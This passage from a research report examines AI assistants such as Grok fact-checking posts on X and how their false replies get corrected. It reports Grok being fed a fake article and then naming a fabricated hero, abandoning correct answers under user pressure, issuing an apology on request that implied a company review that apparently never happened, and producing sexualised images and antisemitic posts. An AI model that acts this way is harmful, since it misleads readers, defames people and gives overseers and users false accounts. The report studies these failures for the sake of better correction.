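An older experiment is more like a thread because it placed a short AI-written fact-check directly beneath a news item. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, and others also saw fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

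ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did far worse with the true ones. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell 12.75 percentage points compared with the group that saw no fact-checks. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose 9.12 points and willingness to share it rose 9.77.

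The second result is surprising, since an uncertain verdict might be expected to make readers more cautious. Perhaps some readers took the lack of a clear denial as a sign that the headline might be true. But this result rests on only two headlines, and the first on four, so something peculiar to those stories could have influenced either number. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not measure the effect of an assistant endorsing a falsehood.

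*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, checked the headlines with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot used GPT 5.1 with web search, and the researchers gave it either a left-leaning or a right-leaning slant. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

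The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version and on whether the headline was true. When one wrongly called a true headline false, average trust fell by 0.96 points in the first experiment and 1.02 in the second. A correct "true" verdict raised trust by 0.93 and 1.09, so for true headlines, wrong verdicts changed trust about as much as right ones. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust rose by a smaller amount, 0.45 and 0.27, but people still trusted the falsehood more than they had before they checked it.

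The study did not reproduce DeVerna and colleagues' finding about unsure verdicts. When the chatbot said that it could not verify a false headline, average trust in the headline fell by 0.49 points in one experiment and 0.66 in the other. For true headlines, the same verdict lowered trust in one experiment and slightly raised it in the other. The chatbots in the newer study had to open with a plain label, whereas ChatGPT 3.5, used in the earlier study, often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information about it. The label "Unverifiable" may sound more like a warning. Without a direct test of the two wordings, it is hard to say whether an unsure reply on X does harm.

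The experiments by He and colleagues did not randomly assign the chatbots' errors, so the headlines that the chatbots got wrong may have been unusually confusing, and people may have been more willing to change their minds about them. Participants also had to ask the chatbot at least one question about each headline before rating it again, which made them more like someone who tags Grok than someone who only reads the thread.

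*@Grok Is This True?* reports the experiment that most closely resembles X, in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. Overall, the fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, though not to those they knew came from Perplexity. So a false reply under Grok's name may mislead one party's supporters more than the other's. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that a chatbot's political slant had only a weak effect on whether people followed it, perhaps because participants did not already associate the chatbots' names with Elon Musk.

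### Which false replies matter most

The number of people a false reply misleads depends on how many see it and what share of them believe it. Audience size varies far more than the share convinced. The effects in these experiments differ by a factor of about ten, from about ten percentage points for a fact-check under a headline to 95% for a conversation with somebody who was unsure. Audiences range from a few dozen people to hundreds of thousands or more. A reply that convinces half of its 44 readers misleads 22 people, while one that convinces only one in fifty of its 500,000 readers misleads 10,000.

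Replies that appear under viral posts, or that someone with a large following repeats, therefore deserve the most attention. Many viral posts are about breaking news, where the assistant is least reliable and readers have little knowledge to help them resist a false reply. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who started with the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Using a model fitted to their data, the researchers estimated that the assistant succeeded in misleading these people 82% of the time when they were 50% confident and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident.

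Among replies with similar audiences, those that wrongly call something false may well do more damage than those that wrongly call something true. In a study by He and colleagues, the first kind of error shifted trust two to four times as much as the second. Wrongly calling something false also pushes people toward a mistake they already tend to make. A review of 67 experimental articles, cited by Wack and Warren, found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. With the photographs from Gaza, for example, users who might otherwise have believed a genuine picture cited Grok as a reason to dismiss it, and some accused other people of lying.

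Audience size is a poor guide to harm when a false reply accuses a private person. A wrong date on a photograph may do little harm if only 40 people read it, but a false accusation with as few readers can get someone fired if one of them sends it to the employer.

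## How a false reply is corrected, and whether the assistant stops repeating it

On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, tackled one of them and took his gun. Grok then told some users that the bystander's name was Edward Crabtree. Reporters and fact-checkers recorded much of what followed, so this is one of the best-documented cases of an embedded assistant making another error after being corrected.

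### The Bondi Beach case

Al-Ahmed disarmed the gunman at about 6:45 p.m., and footage of it was circulating on X about an hour later, according to Indicator. The same day, somebody registered a website called The Daily, which imitated a news outlet. It carried an "exclusive interview" with Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional supposedly speaking from his hospital bed. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) lists some of the errors that showed the site was fake. The Daily's article dated the attack to Saturday afternoon, more than a day too early, and all the other news stories on the site linked to the same page about carbon emissions.

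By about 11 p.m., the television network 7News had identified al-Ahmed, and experts had called The Daily a fake. Grok made its first error about him later, early on Monday morning, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. If that timing is right, Grok could have found reliable reports before it gave the false name.

Two users took offence at a viral post that celebrated al-Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One told Grok to state the hero's "real name", and Grok correctly answered that it was Ahmed. The other then gave Grok the contents of the fabricated article. Grok replied that Crabtree had pinned the attacker down, had received a visit from the prime minister and was in line for a bravery award.

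Grok soon repeated the name in other threads. It contradicted a post praising al-Ahmed by telling a confused user that the hero was Crabtree, and it mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book. Information Age saw several other accounts try to feed Grok false information, with varying success.

Grok also misdescribed genuine pictures. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* quotes a reply in which Grok said the video of al-Ahmed was an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it might be staged. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reproduces a reply that identified al-Ahmed as an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days, and claimed that the hostage's family and CNN had confirmed this. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Grok said another scene from the attack was from a cyclone earlier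 that year.

Users did most of the correcting. After one pressed Grok to re-evaluate its answer about the cyclone, it correctly identified the footage as coming from Bondi Beach. Another told his followers that Grok had given him the wrong name. Silk (2025) reported in *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* that X users also added a Community Note to the palm-tree reply. The note called the reply misleading and confirmed that the video was real. It is a rare example of a note on an assistant's own answer.

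Grok's replies gradually became more accurate, but Information Age found that it still occasionally gave the false name. When the magazine asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named al-Ahmed and traced the Crabtree story to The Daily. Information Age, AFP and the Sydney Morning Herald each asked xAI, Grok's developer, for comment and received the same automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

Community Notes contributors also responded to false claims about al-Ahmed. Indicator found 358 relevant notes written between 14 and 16 December, a count that doesn't show how many notes readers saw. On the day of the attack, more than 11% of all new notes were about him. Indicator considered the conditions close to ideal because the event had drawn raters with many different opinions, and reputable sources had debunked the hoax quickly, so volunteers didn't have to investigate it themselves. Even so,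 it judged that the episode exposed the program's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Meanwhile, a single X post with the false name collected more than 2,000 reposts, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*.

### No single text to amend

Grok gave the false name in separate replies, so correcting one left the others as they were. When a newspaper publishes the wrong name, an editor can change the article and add a line explaining the change. Earlier readers may never see the correction, but everyone who opens the link afterward will see the right name.

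A correction in a thread also doesn't normally change the model. The user's objection and Grok's new answer become part of that conversation, but Grok answers questions elsewhere without them unless a search finds them. A company can retrain the model or change its instructions, but a user can't do either by arguing with it.

A newspaper's correction also implies that someone there investigated and accepted responsibility, while an assistant's self-correction may show only that a user objected. Grok gave up a correct answer about al-Ahmed when one user supplied a fake article, and a wrong answer about the cyclone when another user objected. A reader who didn't already know the facts would have had trouble telling which change was the improvement.

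*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured this kind of pressure on four small open models with 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, the researchers showed it answers from six invented peers and asked again. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models then abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. The effect was smaller when all six peers were right, which raised the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%.

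The imbalance may be smaller than it looks. Half of the peers in the comparison condition already supported the right answer, so unanimous support had less room to help. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. When the peers unanimously supported a wrong answer, one model abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and another only 18.4%. Grok is much larger than any of the models tested, and users on X can give reasons and links, while these peers gave only an answer, so we can't infer much about Grok from these percentages. But the experiment suggests that a model backing down is weak evidence that it was wrong.

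Models may seldom withdraw a wrong answer unless someone challenges it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), three small models withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. Separate verification questions had shown that the models could recognise these answers as incorrect. Of all the answers they withdrew, 77% to 99% were wrong. If Grok behaves similarly, it will leave most of its false replies uncorrected until somebody challenges them.

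### Apologies on request

An assistant may also apologise even if nobody at the company has decided to. In late December 2025, Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls for a user. Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and others then reported that Grok had apologised and was fixing its safeguards. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note". In response to another request, for "a defiant non-apology", Grok told critics to log off.

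According to the first message, xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt found no evidence of this, and Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that the company had made no statement for days. Nearly a week after the apology appeared, WIRED reporters saw Grok take less than five minutes to publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress.

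Reuters corrected its story by changing the headline and adding more reporting, but the old wording remained in the article's web address.

### What a later reader can find

A self-correction leaves the most evidence in the thread, because the false reply stays up and readers can compare it with the objection and the new answer further down. The thread doesn't show whether the cause of the error is gone. Still, Grok's explanation of the Crabtree name deserves more trust than its "prompt injection" claim of August 2026, because people could check that the Daily existed and look up its registration date.

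Deletion leaves readers with less information than any other kind of correction. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after an update, and X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. Someone who returned to check a deleted reply would have found it missing, with no explanation of whether it had been false, offensive or removed by the user who prompted it. Deletion also makes screenshots harder to judge, because there's no original to compare them with.

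On the Saturday, xAI apologised and described instructions that had told Grok to reply like a human and not to worry about offending people. The Decoder reported that xAI blamed an outdated instruction for making Grok mirror the tone of extremist posts, and called the episode an isolated incident. xAI had also blamed a change to Grok's instructions for its replies about "white genocide" in South Africa two months earlier.

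People can learn from a statement like this what the company thinks went wrong and what it has changed, which they can't learn from a self-correction or a deletion. But a reader would still have had to work out whether the answer they remembered was affected.

After Bondi, xAI's automated reply gave readers no such information. The palm-tree reply had a note beneath it, and the cyclone reply had a correction in its thread. For the other replies, readers had to rely on news coverage or ask Grok again, which might not produce a better answer.

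### Full Fact's retest

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing whether chatbots' answers improved after it published an article checking a claim. Its reporters asked the chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publication and asked again afterwards. They tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Google's Gemini, all through the API.

In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 from before the fact-checks appeared and six from afterwards. Each entry in its published lists covers one claim, and often more than one chatbot got it wrong. Grok was wrong in 23 of the first 33.

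Many of the answers improved after the fact-checks. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real then answered correctly, as did those that had misread a Green Party campaign video. Grok also stopped claiming that an AI-generated picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire was real, and referred to Full Fact's article.

Five of the six later entries were errors that persisted after publication. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. The newest Gemini model tested still misdated a video of a march and still called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. Grok still replied that two fakes were real: an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest and a picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

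The sixth error was new. Grok had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check, it dropped the quotation but claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

If Full Fact retested all 33 claims, errors persisted after the fact-check in five of them, or about 15%. All five concerned pictures or videos, but so did most of the original errors. Perhaps a chatbot that misjudges what a picture shows also searches for the wrong thing, and so never finds the article that would correct it.

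This is probably an optimistic estimate for false replies in general, because each chatbot had access to a new article on the exact claim, and most false replies will never get one. Chance would also have produced some improvement. If answers vary and researchers recheck only the wrong ones, some will be right the second time even if nothing has changed. But chance can't explain all of the improvement, since several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's work.

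Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through an API for developers. The company said it had tested the same claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact contacted it, and that Gemini had consistently debunked them. X didn't respond. Testing through the API may favour Grok, since *@Grok Is This True?* found it more accurate there than in public threads.

### Why a corrected error can return

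A fact-check adds an accurate page to the web but doesn't remove the false ones. For a story as prominent as Bondi, the debunkings may soon outnumber the false pages. An obscure rumour might have one fact-check and dozens of posts repeating it, so an assistant that searches for it may retrieve mostly the posts.

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) examined how AI writers handle a mixture of false and correct claims. Four models wrote short articles about twelve subjects over five rounds. The source material they received in every round included three times as many items with a false claim as with the correct one. From the third round onwards, one version of the experiment also gave the models their own earlier articles as source material, while the other gave them outside material instead.

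By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the models' articles were recycled, compared with 85 of 96 when they weren't. But 14 articles in the recycled group endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the other group. The models' articles had become more cautious about the claim but kept repeating it, often attributing it to other people.

Recycling made only a small difference, and one model, Kimi, produced six of the seven extra articles with the false claim. Even without recycling, 85 articles, nearly nine in ten, contained the false claim because the outside sources kept supplying it.

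Liu then removed only the false details from some of the earlier articles and had two models write new ones. This made almost no difference. On the twelve main subjects, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the falsehood without rejecting it when the earlier articles were intact, compared with 36 of 48 after the edits. In one case, Liu removed Houston, the false location of a NASA briefing, but it reappeared in the next article because the other sources still mentioned it. Deleting one of Grok's false replies could likewise fail to stop it from repeating the claim while the page it drew on remains online.

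Grok's false replies can become sources for its later answers. Grok can search public posts on X, including its own replies and other people's screenshots and paraphrases of them. In July 2025, it gave its surname as "MechaHitler", which came from a meme about its own posts. How often Grok picks up its own mistakes this way is unknown. A false reply found in a search could look like independent support for the claim, especially if a user has repeated it without mentioning Grok.

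Grok's answers to the same question also vary. Suppose a third of its answers about the Bondi hero were wrong at first, and news coverage cut this to one in a hundred. Another 5,000 questions would still produce about 50 false replies, but a journalist who asked once would very likely get the right name and might reasonably conclude the problem was over. Users who wanted the wrong name could also try pasting in the fake article again.

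### Claims that a model learned in training

Some falsehoods come from the model's training data, and the model can repeat them without running a search. Retracted scientific papers are a useful test of this because the journal has formally withdrawn the work and usually says so on the paper's page. A model trained on the findings may not have been trained on the retraction notice.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted, and when they answered correctly, their reasons were often wrong. They almost never made the opposite mistake, producing only 28 false claims of retraction from the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that had not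 been retracted.

These models were asked directly about retraction. A question about a retracted finding does even less to prompt a model to mention the retraction. In an earlier study, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate each of 217 articles 30 times. All the articles had been retracted by journals or flagged by critics, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any other concern.

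Searching should help, and Thelwall makes an exception for models that check online. Grok can often do this, but the model controls whether it searches, so a user who asks about an old and familiar claim may get an answer based only on its training.

Retraction Watch also reports a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also made the opposite mistake, marking almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by other people named Boldt. Perhaps they associated Boldt's work with problems but had not learned which papers were affected.

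## How soon corrections arrive and who sees them

In Bobek and colleagues' sample from the spring of 2025, Grok replied a median of 2.68 minutes after a user tagged it. When a post that users had asked Grok about received a helpful Community Note, the first one appeared a median of 21 hours after the post.

If someone publishes a misleading post at noon and each later step takes the median time, a user asks Grok to verify the post at about 6 p.m. and gets an answer by 6:05. Another user requests a Community Note at about 7:30, a contributor writes one at 10 p.m., and the note becomes visible at 9 a.m. the next day. Few real posts would follow this schedule exactly, since the medians come from different groups of posts. But in 85.7% of the cases where a post eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok about it before the note appeared, so anyone who read the answer at that stage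 had no note to check it against.

The waits were shorter in Wack and Warren's data from January and February 2026. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the displayed notes, 82.7% were visible within a day of that question, but one in ten took more than about 42 hours.

Bobek and colleagues' medians imply a gap of about 15 hours between question and note, so notes may have become faster. The arrival of AI note writers may be one reason, although human raters still decide which notes appear, according to the R Street Institute (2026), a US think tank. But part of the improvement may come from differences in how the two studies chose posts. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and left out questions about replies.

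*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined about 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts and found that fact-checking comments from ordinary users tend to appear before Community Notes. The posts averaged about 1,200 comments each, though, so a reader could easily miss the correction.

### Notes on the questioned post

These timings are for notes on the post a user asked about, not on Grok's answer. A note can still contradict the answer indirectly. If Grok wrongly labels a post true and a note later labels it misleading, people who then open the thread can see both. But the note is about the post's claim and is unlikely to mention Grok.

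Most questioned posts never get a note. Of the 29,294 top-level posts (those that were not replies) in Wack and Warren's sample, contributors had written a note on 15.6%, and only 3.3% had a displayed one. The posts had been up for at least seven months by then, so more time would probably have made little difference. Even among the fifth with the most likes, only 6.2% had a displayed note, compared with 0.1% of the fifth with the fewest.

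Bobek and colleagues found a similar shortage in 2025. Users had requested notes on 11.2% of the 69,157 posts in the sample, but contributors wrote them for only 4.9%, and raters found fewer than a fifth of those notes helpful. The number of questions Grok received about a post didn't predict whether the post would get a helpful note. Note writers seem not to notice when many people ask Grok about a post, or not to act on it.

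Wack and Warren's figures suggest that notes contradicted at most roughly a tenth of Grok's wrong endorsements. Grok judged 9,785 of the posts in their study to be true, and 152 of these had displayed notes. An AI model classified 98 of the notes as saying that the post's central claim was false. If about one in ten of Grok's clear verdicts is wrong, as the comparisons with other judges suggest, Grok endorsed a falsehood in about 980 of the 9,785 posts. The upper limit of a tenth assumes that all 98 notes were right and that each was on a different post.

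When Grok makes the opposite error and calls an accurate post false, the figure is zero, because X doesn't display notes that defend a post. Contributors still wrote such notes on about 600 of the 9,257 posts that Grok judged false, though in some of these cases the note was no doubt wrong and Grok was right.

### Notes on Grok's own replies

Contributors can put a note on one of Grok's replies, as they did with the palm-tree reply after the Bondi attack. Nobody seems to have published a count of such notes, but a researcher with a list of Grok's posts should be able to make one by matching the list to the data X releases on every note.

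The closest available evidence comes from Wack and Warren, who found one displayed note among 5,384 replies by other people. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in a thousand. Perhaps half of those replies were accurate and needed no note, so a better guess for the rate among false replies is about one in 2,700.

At the same rate, nearly all of Grok's false replies would go without a note. If Grok and Perplexity's bot together post about 3,000 false replies a week in English, an estimate based on their request volume and a one-in-ten error rate, about one of those replies would receive a displayed note.

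Even this may be too optimistic for a typical reply, which few raters will see. A reply that goes viral or appears during a major news event is more likely to get a note. Those replies also mislead the most people, so notes may be able to address a larger share of the harm than of the replies.

A self-correction can be much faster than a note. Grok answers objections as quickly as it answers questions, so it might withdraw a false claim within a minute of being challenged. The delay comes from waiting for someone to challenge the claim, since at least half of Grok's replies get no answer.

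### What a note does to later sharing

When a note does appear, people share the post much less. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts from March to June 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. They estimated how a post would have spread without its note using synthetic control, which combines other posts into a comparison that had been spreading in the same way before the note appeared. After a note appeared, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than the comparison predicted. The reduction in views was smaller.

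A larger study found a stronger effect. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) analyzed 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired posts that displayed a note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by an average of 62.0%. The 2026 published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, reported a reduction of 61.2%.

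Much of the gap between the two studies' estimates comes from the different periods they covered. Slaughter and colleagues point out that the other team's monthly estimates for March to June 2023 were between 45.6% and 55.2%, close to their own. The effect was about 25% when X first opened the program to the public and reached about 70% by mid-2024.

X's recommendation algorithm does not penalise posts with notes, according to the 2026 version, so the drop must come from users deciding not to share them. This is good evidence that people who see a note take it seriously, but much weaker evidence of how many people the note helps, because most of the sharing has usually happened by the time the note appears.

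In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. On average, posts that received a note got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halved every 6.25 hours, about 87% of all reposts would come before the note. Cutting the other 13% by 62% would lower the total by only about 8%. A note could prevent more reposts when a post keeps spreading for days, but a 62% reduction after the note can still mean a small reduction overall.

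Late notes also reduced subsequent sharing less. Notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours.

None of these percentages includes people who saw the post before the note appeared. If 100,000 people see a false post and views follow the same pattern as reposts, about 87,000 of them see it without a note. The note may stop the post from reaching some of the others and warn the rest, but it doesn't change what the 87,000 believe unless they return to the post or hear about the correction some other way.

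A note can also lead the author to delete the post. Authors deleted 17.3% of the posts with displayed notes, compared with 9.8% of those whose notes never appeared. Deletion protects people who haven't seen the post yet, but it also removes the note.

Reducing sharing would achieve very little for most of Grok's replies, because the median reply has no reposts. Most people who will ever see such a reply have probably seen it before anyone thinks of writing a note. The exceptions are the few replies that spread widely, and screenshots, which are separate posts and would need their own notes.

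### Notifications

X tries to reach some of the people who have already moved on by notifying users who engaged with a post that later received a note. It has done this since 2023, according to Social Media Today. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), the user must have liked, reposted or replied to the post, and the note must have been visible for 24 hours. For the imaginary post published at noon, the notification would go out about 45 hours later.

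X probably waits 24 hours to avoid alerting thousands of people to a correction that is no longer displayed. Notes can lose their displayed status, as the one about Jacqueline Kennedy did within about a day. The wait also gives a false claim another day to circulate among people who have already shared it.

On 8 July 2026, Musk announced that X would also send these users a chat message, without saying when. Engadget suggested that a message might be harder to ignore than a notification. But the message would go only to people who had interacted with the post, so anyone who read it without interacting would still not be notified.

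That is a serious gap for an assistant's replies. A typical reply from Grok has no likes, reposts or answers, so if it received a note, X would have no readers to notify. X also alerts the author of a noted post after six hours, but that alert would go to Grok rather than to a reader.

Notifications are more useful when the note is on the questioned post. A user who tags Grok beneath a post has replied to it, so they should be notified of any note it later receives. If Grok had wrongly endorsed the post, they would then learn that something was wrong. They are perhaps the most valuable person to reach, since they cared enough to ask and may have repeated the answer. But only 3.3% of questioned posts have displayed notes, so this can't happen often.

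### Fact-checks and the people who need them

Professional fact-checks take longer still. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter. They started with the rumours and searched for fact-checks of each one, so they could also see which ones fact-checkers had missed.

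Wack and colleagues found fact-checks for 63 of the rumours, or 47%. A rumour's popularity made surprisingly little difference to whether it was checked. The type of claim mattered more, and they found fact-checks for all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. They think fact-checkers understandably prefer claims that are easy to disprove over first-person accounts. A false reply from an AI assistant that accuses a private person of something might be less likely to be fact-checked for the same reason.

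The median first fact-check came four days after the rumour appeared and three days after discussion of it peaked. By then, users had published 79% of the posts about a typical rumour. Nearly a third of the fact-checks took more than a week. During this delay, an embedded assistant can keep repeating the rumour, and each answer reaches a few new readers.

Only 1.2% of posts about the 63 rumours then linked to a fact-check. Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about right-leaning rumours, but only 10% of the posts with fact-checks of those rumours. Left-leaning users wrote 80% of those fact-checking posts and mostly shared the fact-checks with one another. Replies were an exception, since 43% of the replies containing a fact-check were from a left-leaning user to a right-leaning one.

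These figures cover only what people posted, and many more may have read a fact-check without sharing it. The study also looked only for links to published fact-checks, so it would have missed users who explained the error in their own words. Still, given these figures, it seems unlikely that most people who saw the rumours also saw a rebuttal.

Guess and colleagues (2020), cited by Wack and colleagues, came closer to measuring what people read. They found that during the 2016 US election, fewer than 3% of people exposed to an article containing misinformation also read the matching fact-check.

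Many people miss corrections because they see little about the subject at all, though avoiding sources that might contradict them is another explanation. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, combined a national survey with data on people's online behaviour. They found that most supporters of Donald Trump encountered hardly any content about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections, whether it supported the claims or challenged them. People are even less likely to come across a correction about a stranger in a photograph than one about a subject that dominated American politics.

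The 3% figure could be too low for a thread on X. The fact-checks of 2016 were separate articles, often on separate websites, while a note or self-correction appears close to the original error, and anyone who goes back to the thread has a fair chance of seeing it. But many false replies are never corrected, and few readers have a reason to go back. Nobody appears to have measured what share of the people who read an assistant's false reply later see it corrected. If the share were 3%, about one of a typical reply's 44 views would come from someone who also saw the correction, most likely the user who asked the question.

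## What a correction does to the beliefs of people who read it

Few people who read a false reply are likely to see it corrected. Those who do usually believe the claim less afterwards, but often still more than if they had never read it. Psychologists have studied this continued influence effect since the 1980s, mostly with invented news stories that participants read in one sitting. Reading such a story is very different from reading a thread on X, but it lets researchers compare people who read a false claim and its correction with similar people who read neither.

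### The warehouse fire

The best-known of these stories describes a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced it in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made it the field's standard test with a 1994 article.

For *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about an investigation into a fire, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message withdrew this and said the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read the withdrawal on the next page, and the other near the end of the booklet. The third group read from the start that the closet was empty.

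The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered questions. Some questions were about facts in the messages, and others required a guess, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The researchers counted the answers consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly. Students who had never read about these materials gave an average of 1.3 such answers. Those who read the late correction gave 3.5, and those who read the immediate one gave 4.0.

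Forgetting the correction can't explain the difference. Every student in the late group and 91% of those in the immediate group referred to it accurately in one of the tests, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers left out the students who hadn't.

Indirect questions can pick up an influence that a direct question misses. In a later experiment in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), 64.5% of students mentioned the paint or gas at least once without saying that it had not been there, but only 13.1% named it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Some of these students had never read a correction, so the figures don't measure the effect of a correction.

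The indirect method also has a weakness, because it may count some guesses as continued influence. A student who has to account for explosions and toxic fumes may mention gas cylinders because the story offers no better explanation, even if the student doesn't believe the cylinders existed.

A close replication also found the effect, but it was smaller. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, gave 44 French-speaking adults a translation of the story. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the withdrawn detail. People who had read the false detail and its correction gave those answers 21.7 of a possible 60 points, compared with 15.8 from people who had never read the detail. An even split would have produced 15.

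Researchers usually report such a gap as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap in the French study was 0.69, which means that about three-quarters of the people who had read the false detail would score above the other group's average. In the original 1994 experiment, the gap was 1.52, which would put about 94% above the other group's average. The French study had only 44 participants, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

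Another attempt gave a less clear result. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the story online with a comparison group that read a correction denying the presence of paint and gas, but not the earlier claim that they were there. According to Laurent and colleagues, this group mentioned the materials as often as the group that had read the false claim first. The experimenters thought the denial itself had put the idea into people's heads, but the result could also mean that the correction had completely removed the false claim's influence.

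### Why a withdrawn claim keeps its influence

An early explanation was that readers draw conclusions from a claim before it is corrected and then fail to find and revise them all. If so, an immediate correction should work much better than a late one, because readers have had less time to draw conclusions. In the 1992 experiment it worked no better, so people must also use the withdrawn detail when they reason about the fire afterwards.

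Johnson and Seifert favor the explanation that a plain denial leaves a gap. The paint and gas explained why the fire was so fierce, and without them nothing does. In their 1993 paper, they tested this with 81 students, some of whom read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table shows the average number of inferences that blamed the paint and gas, and the number of direct mentions of them.

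| What students read | Inferences blaming paint and gas | Direct mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a plain denial | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain denial made almost no difference. Students who were also given arson as an explanation for the fire blamed the paint and gas almost as rarely as students who had never read about them. They still mentioned the materials often, so they remembered the false detail, but they had mostly stopped treating it as a cause.

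Another experiment in the same paper shows that remembering a detail isn't enough to create the effect. Some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Four in five remembered this, yet they averaged only 1.13 answers that blamed such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet, and then read the correction, averaged 3.40. People seem to hold on to a false detail when it helps them explain what happened.

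A rival explanation is that both the claim and the correction stay in memory, but a familiar claim comes to mind automatically, while retrieving the fact that it was false takes effort. High recall of the correction doesn't rule this out, since a student may remember the correction when asked about it but not think of it when explaining an explosion. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) cites evidence for this account, including stronger effects for more familiar claims.

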